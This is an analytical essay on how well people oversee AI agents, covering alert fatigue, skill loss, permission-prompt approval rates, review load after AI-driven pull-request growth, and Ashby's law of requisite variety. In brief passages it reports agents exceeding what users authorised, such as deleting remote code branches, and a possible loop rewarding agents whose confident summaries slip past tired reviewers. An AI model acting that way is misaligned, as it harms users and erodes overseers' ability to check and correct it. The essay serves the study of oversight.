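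### Alerts in hospitals and security teams

Doctors are a closer comparison to bulk reviewers than pilots are, because their software interrupts them all day with alerts to accept or dismiss. These might warn that two medicines interact or suggest a vaccine. Clinicians override many of these alerts, and researchers commonly attribute this to "alert fatigue", a term that covers at least two ideas. One is overload, where too many alerts arrive together for the clinician to sort the useful ones from the rest. The other is desensitisation, where people respond less and less to an alert the longer they have been receiving it.

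*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both using the electronic records of 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. From January 2010 to June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders and almost no drug alerts.

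Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who received more reminders per patient visit accepted a smaller share of them. After adjusting for other differences, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

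The median was 3.2 reminders per visit. If one more reminder caused a 30% drop in the acceptance rate at that level, clinicians would accept about 8% fewer reminders in total (4.2 × 0.7 = 2.94, compared with 3.2). Adding a useful reminder could then reduce the amount of recommended care. But the study was observational, so it can't establish that the extra reminders caused the difference. Clinicians with more reminders may have had patients with more complicated problems, and the adjustment for illness may not have fully accounted for this. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which is the opposite of what we would expect from overload alone. Ancker and colleagues suspect that some unmeasured feature of the patients explains this.

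They found no link between acceptance and the number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year. This doesn't rule out the possibility that overload harms review, because the records contained no measure of time pressure. A yearly total is a poor measure of how busy a clinician was in any given hour, since 2,000 patients a year could be spread out evenly or packed into a few afternoons a week.

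Desensitisation received little support either. Ancker and colleagues tracked 46 clinicians' monthly acceptance rates for six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, which concerned flu vaccination for older patients, many of whom had probably had the injection elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to settle the matter, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Mitchell and colleagues cite Ancker and colleagues' study to support tracking how acceptance rates shift with fatigue, but its strong results are differences between clinicians, not changes in the same clinician as fatigue sets in.

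The most serious difficulty is that an override may be correct. Ancker and colleagues report that clinicians in earlier studies overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, and that many of these overrides draw on knowledge missing from the record. They could not assess each of the more than one million decisions individually. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 52% when they had accepted it the first time. The higher rate could be a reflex, but a doctor whose patient declined a vaccine in March may also not want to ask again in May.

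Better evidence of harm comes from studies in which experts examine the decisions themselves. Ancker and colleagues describe a study by Miller and colleagues in which reviewers checked patients' charts to identify drug alerts that clinicians had overridden inappropriately. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. However, a systematic review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. This comparison is crude because hospitals' alerts may differ in quality as well as number.

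Other hospital research suggests that the relevance and timing of alerts may matter as much as their volume. In the interviews reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. One clinician felt no fatigue from useless alerts because staff had stopped relying on them. A good alert in the same format would therefore probably go unread. Of the 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors reviewed in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 reported negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Staff sometimes ignored alarms that could have indicated a deteriorating patient, and in some cases they disabled alarms on purpose.

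Security analysts do similar work at a screen. Their software groups unusual network traffic into alerts, and an analyst must investigate each one to determine whether it is an attack. According to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, most alerts are false positives, and the work is monotonous but demands close attention for long periods. Analysts therefore face both rare targets and a high volume of alerts. If an agent triaged the alerts first, analysts would also have to contend with its opinion.

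When tired clinicians dismiss one of these alerts, they may let a problem through, but they have to disagree with the software to do it. A tired reviewer lets a problem through by agreeing with an agent that has presented its work as in order. The tendency to trust automation and the wish to clear the queue therefore both push the reviewer towards approval. How often people approve agents' requests has to be measured separately, since it can't be predicted from the 30% figure for clinical reminders.

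The finding about repeats does seem likely to carry over. If a coding agent asks permission to run the same harmless command 20 times in an afternoon, its user comes to expect nothing new from these requests. When the 21st request shows a different command in the same box, the user has little reason to read it closely.

### Losing the ability to check

Mackworth's observers recovered after half an hour's rest, but a lost skill takes longer to rebuild. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues restate it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness of the situation decline, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most.

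An accounts clerk who matches 60 invoices a day by hand learns what each supplier usually charges and notices a strange amount at once. If an agent takes over the routine invoices and passes on only those it can't resolve, the clerk gets the hardest cases and does less and less of the routine work that taught them what a normal invoice looks like. They may also not know about recent changes, such as a supplier's price rise last month, because they no longer handle the invoices that showed it.

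Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that extended use of automation weakens the abilities that oversight needs. The people who oversee agents usually also use them, so the longer they do it, the worse they get at catching errors.

Studies of sustained AI use report lost skill, weaker critical thinking and less ability to recognise abnormal cases. Early findings also suggest reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but measuring brain activity during essay writing doesn't test whether someone can spot a bad payment. Developers have written that watching over a coding agent is dull and that it is hard to stay engaged. In 17 interviews, Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers took shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent would do what its plan said, or that code was correct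 because it had passed its tests. The interviews show that developers do this, but not that the same people reviewed more carefully before they had agents.

Most of this evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, so the claim about people who review an agent's work is an inference. Its strength depends on how they review. A clerk who opens the invoice and the order every time still practises comparing them, while one who reads only the agent's explanation practises judging whether an explanation sounds right. The argument is therefore more convincing for people who already skim, and a team with a utilisation above 1 has to skim or fall behind. Overload could then reduce skill, and the loss of skill would add to the overload. Mitchell and colleagues call for empirical research on how these abilities decline in different workplaces.

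Mitchell and colleagues also describe the risk of a feedback loop between the overseer and the agent, though they do not measure it in a deployed agent. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by users' reactions. If a tired reviewer approves whatever is fluent, and a developer counts that approval as a success, training may favour agents that write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. This would make the next reviewer's job harder. Each step is plausible, but the loop needs all of them to hold. A developer who checks approvals against an independent measure of whether the work was correct would break it.

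One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. The paper replies that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while following a plan with many steps. It also argues that agents change too quickly for people to catch up. The point about difficulty is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Some of the behaviour the paper presents as a problem may be adaptation. A developer who stops reading prototype code line by line and saves the effort for production code has learned something useful about where errors matter.

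The adaptation argument is weakest for people who never did the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues point out that someone who learns a task with AI from the start may never develop an expert's reasoning skills. An experienced clerk can at least notice that a job that used to be easy has become hard. A new employee who has only approved an agent's matches cannot make that comparison, and neither can the firm, because it has no record of the employee's unaided work.

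## What has been measured where people review agents' work?

Almost all the direct measurements come from software development, where the tools record every approval and pull request. Most agents also work there, as the title of The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* suggests. Developers have an advantage over an accounts clerk because they can usually run what the agent made and see whether it works, so figures about them may be a poor guide to how people review refunds or payments.

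### Approving commands one at a time

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

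Anthropic thinks an approval rate as high as 97% suggests that many users click by reflex, but it also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. Suppose two developers each get 1,000 prompts, 20 of which ask for something harmful, and each rejects 30, for an approval rate of 97%. The first reads every prompt and rejects all 20 harmful ones, plus 10 harmless ones out of caution. The second picks the 30 at random and, on average, stops fewer than one of the harmful ones.

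The approval rate also barely reflects the mistakes that matter most. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who approves every dangerous command has an approval rate only 0.1 percentage points higher than one who rejects them all. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that users became less careful, the agent got better at choosing commands, or the mix of prompts changed.

The rejected plans show that users of the same tool do not approve everything out of habit. But users often reject a plan to ask for a different one, so the 39% doesn't measure how closely anyone reads a command.

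Many commands never produce a prompt, because users can write a rule that permanently allows a type of command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, and Anthropic found that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules are very broad. Some allow any command, and others allow any Python program, which can do almost as much. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

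The 97% therefore leaves out sessions in which people had already decided to approve everything, which makes users look more careful than they are. It also leaves out many routine commands that users had allowed in advance, so the commands that still needed approval were riskier than the agent's commands in general.

### A dangerous command among the prompts

Researchers can test whether people notice bad requests by adding seeded errors, items known to be bad, to the review stream and counting how many reviewers catch them. Anthropic did this through a research vendor in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The software never ran that command, so approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

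Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI model decides whether an action may go ahead. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

The testers did much worse than the volunteers in Wolfe and colleagues' visual search experiment, who still found 70% of rare targets. But those volunteers only had to search, while the testers were trying to finish a coding task that the prompts interrupted. Most developers who use an agent are in the same position as the testers.

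With this many testers, chance would shift the result by only about two percentage points either way. It is less clear how well the testers represent developers working on their own projects. They had no files of their own to lose, and could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment would do damage. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what for, which might have made them more careful or more eager to finish. Developers may well catch more than 13.6% of the commands that threaten their own work.

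On the other hand, real mistakes may be harder to recognise than a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents went beyond what the user wanted. In one, the agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project) from a remote copy of the code. Deleting old branches is normal for developers, so to see the problem, the user would have had to notice which branches the command would delete and that they were on the remote copy.

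Anthropic also reports that testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce such a drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Someone who clicks through quickly reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner and may be less likely to read the next one. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared. Planting several dangerous commands in each session would allow a comparison within the same person, although a tester who noticed the first would probably look out for more.

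The company also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. An AI model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the system flags more minor problems in auto mode, the share with serious harm will be lower there even if auto mode prevents nothing.

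Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so independent researchers would need to repeat the experiment before anyone could rely on the exact figures. In an earlier, more cautious post, Anthropic reported that the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and called switching to it from careful manual approval "arguably a regression". In the August post, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Both posts can be right if careful manual approval is rare, and the experiment with testers is the best evidence so far that it is.

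### What changes as users gain experience

New Claude Code users turn on fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often, according to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's study of agent autonomy. They may have learned where the agent is reliable, or they may have grown tired of prompts. Some of the difference may also come from who keeps using the tool. People who have completed hundreds of sessions have presumably had good results, and those who had bad results may have stopped much earlier.

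The work people give agents is also changing. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent debugging fell by nearly half over seven months. Users increasingly had the agent carry out whole jobs, such as deploying and running code, analysing data or writing documents. Anthropic compared the tasks with freelance job postings and estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25%. A user who delegates a whole job makes fewer decisions, but each decision covers more of the agent's work.

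Much less is known about agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. Anthropic says it can't reliably tell which of these companies' requests belong to the same session, and it has limited knowledge of how they build their agents. It can count approvals in its own coding tool, but it can't see whether an employee at an insurance company checked a claim before the agent paid it. Some systems now have several agents working together for hours, so even a company with complete logs would have to decide what counts as one piece of work to review.

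Automatic approval can also shift review work from individual commands to finished pull requests. Anthropic reports that users on team and enterprise plans that adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. One customer, Nuro, runs research agents overnight without anyone having to approve each command, and the finished pull requests are all waiting for review in the morning.

### A company that doubled its output

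In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company shared the data but took no part in the analysis.

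In early 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the figure was 44.3, 2.09 times as many, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Researchers compared developers' output before and after they began using AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by about 1.46. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the increase, because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily.

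The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because more developers were contributing, while the number of people reviewing grew by a factor of only 1.5. Whatever caused the increase, the load per reviewer roughly doubled. If each person's review capacity stayed the same, the team's utilisation doubled too. These figures understate the change, since the median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

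The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. He and colleagues also separated reviews with a written comment from silent approvals, in which a person approves the change without writing anything. The share with a commented review fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying these percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to have:

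| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number of reviewers grew almost as much. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Nearly all the growth in pull requests was therefore in the two categories that leave no evidence of a person's thinking.

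Developers can surely manage more than three commented reviews a month. That figure probably reflects how much time they were willing or able to take from their own coding, which the company was pressing them to speed up. A few people also reviewed far more than everyone else, so their load could have been much heavier than the median suggests.

Meanwhile, the share of pull requests reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%. Anyone who counted reviews by people and software together would have seen review activity grow. Automated accounts, including some that do jobs other than reviewing, produced about 38% of the review records and half of all comments, so He and colleagues had to identify and remove them to measure what people did.

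### Where the waiting went

The hypothetical payments firm could let its backlog grow or tell its reviewers to hurry. The software company's records show signs of a growing backlog, after which the company let more changes through without a person reviewing them.

He and colleagues measured how long pull requests took from the first saved change to a merge or closure. In 2025, as more arrived, the time within which 90% of merged pull requests were finished rose to about 66 hours. It fell in early 2026 because fewer pull requests went through human review, which remained slower than before the increase. For those that received a comment from a human reviewer, the same measure rose from 63 hours before the increase to a peak of about 114, and stayed at around 73 in 2026. Late in the period, the company started to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval instead.

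The paper also compares pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging or closure. They received about 9% more human comments but didn't go through more rounds of revision. He and colleagues suggest that reviewers were engaging more with these pull requests. Or the changes may have been more complicated in ways that line and file counts don't capture.

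These times also include nights, meetings and other work, so a pull request that takes two days to merge may have had five minutes of anyone's attention. The records don't include how long reviewers spent reading, so they can't show whether a silent approval followed half an hour of reading or a glance at the title. About half of all pull requests received a silent approval both before and after the change, but that share could have stayed the same even if the typical silent approval no longer followed a careful check.

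### Was the review still good enough?

The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly, so there was no sudden surge in bad changes being merged and then quickly undone. It is harder to tell from this how good the reviews were.

Review may have remained adequate. Before the increase, half of pull requests got only a silent approval, and many of those approvals may have caught nothing. Developers may have chosen well which changes could go without a human check, AI reviewers may have caught many of the faults that people used to catch, or the agents may have made fewer faults. Developers' AI-labelled pull requests were also about as likely to get a human review as their other pull requests, so there is no sign that reviewers were letting AI-written code in particular through unchecked.

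Review may also have got worse without affecting these measures. Developers revert a change only when they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide that undoing the change is better than repairing it. With a coding agent, repairing it may be quicker. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before adoption, 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. This pattern could arise if lax review let more faults through and agents made them easy to repair, or if developers had more time to fix old bugs. Without records from the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues can't tell old faults from new ones.

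The researchers also tried to test for new faults. In the week after an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But the author's likelihood of opening a new feature rose by almost as much, which suggests that these authors were busier overall. This is moderately reassuring about faults that appear quickly. The test covers only fixes by the same author within two weeks, so it would miss a fault that a colleague repaired three months later.

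The lower merge rate is also ambiguous. The share of pull requests that the company did not merge rose from 9% to 15%, which would be surprising if reviewers had begun to accept everything. But agents make it easy to start a change and abandon it, so some of the unmerged pull requests may be drafts that their authors dropped.

He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, and that they can't rule out other harms. This seems right. One possible harm is that the team will understand less of its own code, since developers learn about each other's work partly through code review. If nobody except the author reviews a third of the changes, and an agent wrote most of those, fewer people will be able to explain the code when something breaks. This may not affect the number of reverts for years.

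The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools, many recent projects and managers who strongly encouraged AI use. He and his colleagues regard it as a nearly ideal setting for AI to raise output, so other companies may see a smaller increase and less pressure on reviewers. But a company with fewer automated checks could have more trouble even with a smaller increase.

### Review in open-source projects

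Open-source projects provide evidence from many more organisations, but in less detail. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research and development code from 224 organisations and measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a pull request. The rate stayed at about 80% from early 2024 onwards for pull requests with no trace of AI. It was typically lower for pull requests with a trace of AI, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

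This gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, so the lower rate seems to come from a small number of very productive people. Among contributors the paper classes as running fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, when the researchers detected no AI use in any pull request. Their work already got much less review than other contributors' work, so agents can't explain the whole difference.

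The comparison also depends on detecting AI use. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests contained a trace of AI, which is a minimum because developers can use it without leaving a trace. Some pull requests counted as non-AI will contain an agent's code, which would tend to hide any difference between the two groups.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests made by a person together with AI were closed without any explicit review. About two-thirds came from people with no ownership of the code they were changing. Those people's pull requests got through faster and with less scrutiny than core members' did, while the opposite was true of pull requests written without AI. Changes by someone who doesn't know the code would normally warrant more review.

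Still, a maintainer may have read a pull request that has no formal review, since they can merge a short change without writing anything. A closed pull request may also be one that the maintainer refused. Newcomers may be using AI mainly for small corrections that need little discussion, so a fair comparison would have to match changes by size and difficulty.

The open-source study found that pull requests made with AI closed faster on average than others, while He and colleagues found that they took longer. Both findings could be true, because He and colleagues compared each author's own pull requests within the same month, whereas the open-source study compared averages across different people working on different projects.

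### What developers do when they review

Repository data show whether someone approved a change but not what they did beforehand. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked 17 developers directly, in hour-long interviews in July and August 2025. They recruited the developers through professional contacts and referrals. Twelve used agents every day, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years. The researchers chose experienced, heavy users because they expected less experienced people to have the same difficulties more severely.

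The researchers identified four kinds of oversight work: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it runs and reviewing its output afterwards. This division partly reflects the interview questions, which asked what developers did before, during and after a task. The developers talked most about reviewing afterwards and described four shortcuts they used for it.

One approach was to judge the plan and assume the agent had followed it. A developer said he didn't care what the agent did in between, as long as the plan looked right. Another concluded that checking every step was "not scalable" if he wanted to move fast, so he put his effort into a detailed specification for the agent to follow. Judging the plan catches a bad approach early, but it doesn't show whether the agent departed from the plan.

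Developers also relied on tests. One asks the agent to run the tests and show the results, because the results are easier to review than the code. Another thought people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests and made sure the tests captured everything the product's designers wanted. That would be hard to do, and if an agent misunderstands the task and also writes the tests, the code and the tests may contain the same misunderstanding.

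A third shortcut was to skim. One developer looked at the names and inputs of the functions in a change and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data flowed through a large pull request, to check that the main parts were connected properly. Skimming can reveal a missing file or a strange design, but a developer who relies on the agent's diagram or summary may miss whatever it leaves out.

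The fourth was to trust the agent in unfamiliar areas. One developer gives the same request to two agents and has more confidence in the result when they agree. This helps if the agents make different mistakes, but they may make the same one, especially if they run on similar models.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since developers can't examine everything an agent does. The interviews can't show how often people use the shortcuts or how many faults get through as a result. But they do show that a silent approval may follow a line-by-line reading, a look at the test results or a few seconds of skimming, all of which the repository would record in the same way.

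Reviewers may miss faults even when they read every line. One participant used an agent to ship a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and said the code "looked legit", but also that he was no judge of Go. A record of his review would show complete coverage and perhaps a long dwell time, but not that he lacked the knowledge to recognise a subtle fault.

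## What does the law of requisite variety say about human review?

The developer who approved his agent's Go code had time to read every line, but he couldn't have told a subtle fault from correct code. Queueing models don't capture this problem because they only compare how fast work arrives with how fast people get through it. Writers on agent oversight therefore often turn to what the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, called the law of requisite variety. The law concerns what any controller, such as a thermostat or a ship's captain, needs in order to keep things steady. Some recent writers conclude from it that people can't oversee agents without help. Whether that follows depends on a condition that restatements of the law often omit.

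### Twelve errors and three corrections

The variety of a set is the number of different things in it, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits. A pack of 52 playing cards has a variety of 52, or 5.7 bits. If only one thing can happen, the variety is one, or zero bits. Logarithms are convenient because they turn multiplication into addition. In one of Ashby's exercises, a farmer can distinguish 8 classes (3 bits) and his wife can make a different two-way distinction (1 bit), so together they can distinguish 16 classes (4 bits).

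The count depends on what the observer can tell apart. Someone who knows Go well may recognize a dozen kinds of mistake in a page of Go code, while a beginner would take some of them for correct code.

Ashby presents control as a game with a table. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees which row it is and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Suppose an agent's bookkeeping mistakes leave accounts too high by a whole number of euros from 1 to 12. A clerk sees each error but has only three possible corrections: take off nothing, €1 or €2. The table gives the error that remains, in euros:

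| Error found | Take off nothing | Take off €1 | Take off €2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | **1** | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | **1** |
| 4 | **4** | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | **4** | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | **4** |
| 7 | **7** | 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | **7** | 6 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | **7** |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 8 |
| 11 | 11 | **10** | 9 |
| 12 | 12 | 11 | **10** |

No number appears twice in the same column, which means that any one response gives a different outcome for each disturbance. The law depends on this condition.

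Each column contains any given outcome at most once, so each correction can produce that outcome from at most one starting error. With three corrections, the clerk can bring at most three starting errors to the same outcome, such as €1. The 12 starting errors must therefore leave at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes. The bold cells reach this minimum, with remaining errors of €1, €4, €7 and €10.

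The general rule is that the number of outcomes can't be less than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. In bits, division becomes subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses.

Here that is 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, or 4 outcomes. If the disturbances are fixed, Ashby writes, "only variety in R can force down the variety due to D", where R is the regulator and D the disturbance.

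The law limits how many outcomes remain but doesn't determine whether they are good. For example, the choices in bold leave every account wrong. A clerk who wants the accounts to be correct can fix only the errors of €1 and €2, and no choice among the three corrections will fix the other ten.

### A reviewer with three buttons

A person who reviews an agent's requests can typically approve, reject or ask for more information. These three responses give the reviewer a variety of 1.58 bits. A reviewer who always approves has a variety of zero bits, even if the other two options are available. The outcomes then vary as much as the agent's requests do, which Ashby describes as the disturbance having full control over the outcomes.

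Pressing different buttons is not enough, because the choice also has to depend on the request. Ashby gives a version of the law for this, using entropy, a measure of variety that takes into account how often each possibility occurs. Under a condition like the one about columns,

H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) + H(responses | disturbances) − H(responses).

H(responses) measures how much the reviewer's answers vary, and H(responses | disturbances) measures how much they still vary once we know the prompt. The two hypothetical developers each rejected 30 of 1,000 prompts, one after reading them and the other at random, so H(responses) is about 0.19 bits per prompt for both. If the careful developer's answer is fully determined by the prompt, H(responses | disturbances) is zero and the answers can reduce the variety of outcomes. For the developer who rejects at random, H(responses | disturbances)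 is also about 0.19 bits. It cancels H(responses), so the lower limit on the variety of outcomes is as high as if that developer had approved everything.

A reviewer with only three buttons may still be able to control something as versatile as an AI agent. Managers approve and reject their staff's emails every day, even though comparing bits of variety would make that look impossible too. One of Ashby's exercises assumes 10 bits per English word, so a 100-word email would have 1,000 bits, while three buttons give a reviewer only 1.58.

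The argument fails because it ignores the condition that no outcome repeats within a column. When a reviewer rejects an email, nobody receives it, whatever it said, so every entry in the "reject" column is the same. Ashby gives a weaker law for such cases. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes is the number of disturbances divided by the product of k and the number of responses. If no money leaves the account when any of 12 bad payments is rejected, k is 12, and with three responses the minimum is 12/(12 × 3), or a third. There is always at least one outcome, so the law then places no limit on the reviewer.

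In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) state the law without this condition, writing that a regulator with fewer states than its environment can't neutralise all disturbances. But Ashby gives the example of a tortoise's shell, which protects against blows and bites without a separate response to each. Similarly, a reviewer with only approve and reject buttons can keep out any number of different bad payments, as long as the reviewer can tell them from good ones.

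The condition comes closer to holding if the firm also wants the agent's work done properly. One payment request might have the wrong account number, another the wrong currency and a third the wrong amount, and each would need a different correction. A reviewer who can only approve or reject can stop all three payments but can't get the suppliers paid correctly. The number of responses a reviewer needs therefore depends on whether the job is to prevent harm or to get the work right.

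### Knowing which response fits

Wang and colleagues make a useful distinction between the number of responses available to a controller and the number of situations it can tell apart. They argue that the smaller number limits what it can control. They are writing about agents that control their surroundings, but the distinction also applies to people who review agents. The developer who was new to Go could have accepted, rejected or changed any line, but he couldn't tell which response each line needed.

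Conant and Ashby (1970) later took up this link between situations and responses in *Every Good Regulator of a System*, where they set out to prove that a regulator has to be a model of whatever it regulates. They assume that the system's states occur with fixed frequencies and define success as the lowest possible entropy of outcomes, meaning that outcomes vary as little as possible.

Suppose a regulator sometimes produces outcome A and sometimes outcome B in the same situation. If A is at least as common as B overall, producing A slightly more often in this situation would make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator wasn't the best possible. The best regulator must therefore always produce the same outcome in the same situation. If several responses lead to that outcome, it can use just one of them and do equally well. It then follows a rule that assigns one response to each situation,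 which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. A checklist that tells the reviewer to phone the supplier whenever bank details have changed is a rule of this kind, even though it doesn't describe how the agent works. The theorem also covers only the simplest of the best regulators. Conant and Ashby accept that other regulators could do equally well without being models, but these would be needlessly complicated.

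Their definition of success is also odd when applied to review. A reviewer who rejects every payment meets it, because the outcome is always that no money leaves the account. But the firm would soon lose its suppliers because it never paid them.

The assumption of fixed frequencies matters more in practice. Conant and Ashby write that if the system's behaviour changes slowly, the best rule changes with it. A reviewer's habits fit the mistakes the agent used to make. When the developer replaces the underlying model, the new version may make different mistakes, and the reviewer will keep applying a rule that suited the old version until someone notices.

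Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, adds that the theorem applies only to overseers who can observe, decide and affect what happens next. It applies to an auditor who can lower the agent's spending limit after reading last week's traces, but not to one who writes a report on last year's traces and has no further influence.

Conant and Ashby also compare control that acts on the cause of a disturbance with control that acts on the resulting error. A cow senses cold air on its skin and produces more heat before its blood cools. If its brain responded only to blood temperature, the blood would have to cool first. Only control that acts on causes can, in principle, eliminate errors altogether. A firm that changes an agent's instructions only after suppliers complain is responding to errors. Checking requests before the agent acts can prevent errors, but only to the extent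 that the reviewer can recognise a bad request.

### Volume and variety

A thousand tickets from employees who all need the same routine password reset have a volume of 1,000 but a variety of one, so one rule answers them all. At four minutes each, a person would need about 67 hours to handle them, but software could apply the rule in seconds. Twelve contracts governed by the laws of 12 countries might take only a few days to read, but the reader would need to know 12 legal systems. Because size and variety tend to rise together, Ashby warns against blaming size for difficulties that usually come from variety.

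The thousand tickets need only one rule if they are all of one kind. If one of them comes from an unknown address and asks to reset the chief executive's password, someone has to notice that it is different. Sorting tickets into kinds is therefore part of the review, and software that sorts them wrongly will quickly apply the wrong rule.

Variety grows much faster than volume when combinations matter. If each of n items can be in any of k states, there are kⁿ joint states. Ten refunds, each either near the €100 limit or not, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint states. For the 400 refunds between €90 and €99 that went unnoticed at the hypothetical firm, the number is 2⁴⁰⁰, which has 121 digits.

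Reviewers who check each item separately miss these combinations. Suppose an agent submits two identical copies of an invoice, and the firm should pay exactly one. A reviewer who sees one copy at a time, with no record of the other, has no basis for treating them differently, so any rule based on what is on the invoice must approve both or reject both. The reviewer needs to know that the other copy exists. Without that, more time, a fourth button or a deeper knowledge of accounting wouldn't help. The €95 refunds got through for the same reason.

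Janssen gives an example with more serious consequences. One agent reads files about a confidential deal, and another sends messages to a trading desk. Both actions are permitted, and the firm has broken the rules only if information from the files reached the desk through the second agent. A reviewer can't detect this by checking each action against the agents' permissions, or by reading a log that lists the actions without recording where the information in the message came from. The record needs to connect the two events and show what kind of information was involved.

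However, kⁿ overstates the difficulty of finding a pattern, because that doesn't require telling all the joint states apart. To spot the refund problem, the firm only needs to know how many of the 400 refunds were near the limit. That count can take 401 values, from 0 to 400, so its variety is 8.6 bits instead of 400. A manager who only has to decide whether to investigate needs one bit.

Real events are also less varied than the formula allows. British traffic lights have three lamps that could show eight combinations, but Ashby points out that they use only four. He calls this kind of restriction a constraint and argues that a regulator can usually take advantage of it. If duplicate invoices always have the same supplier and amount, sorting by those two fields puts them next to each other. But someone has to know which pattern to look for. A count of refunds near the limit wouldn't reveal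 that confidential information had reached the trading desk.

### What people can do and what they will do

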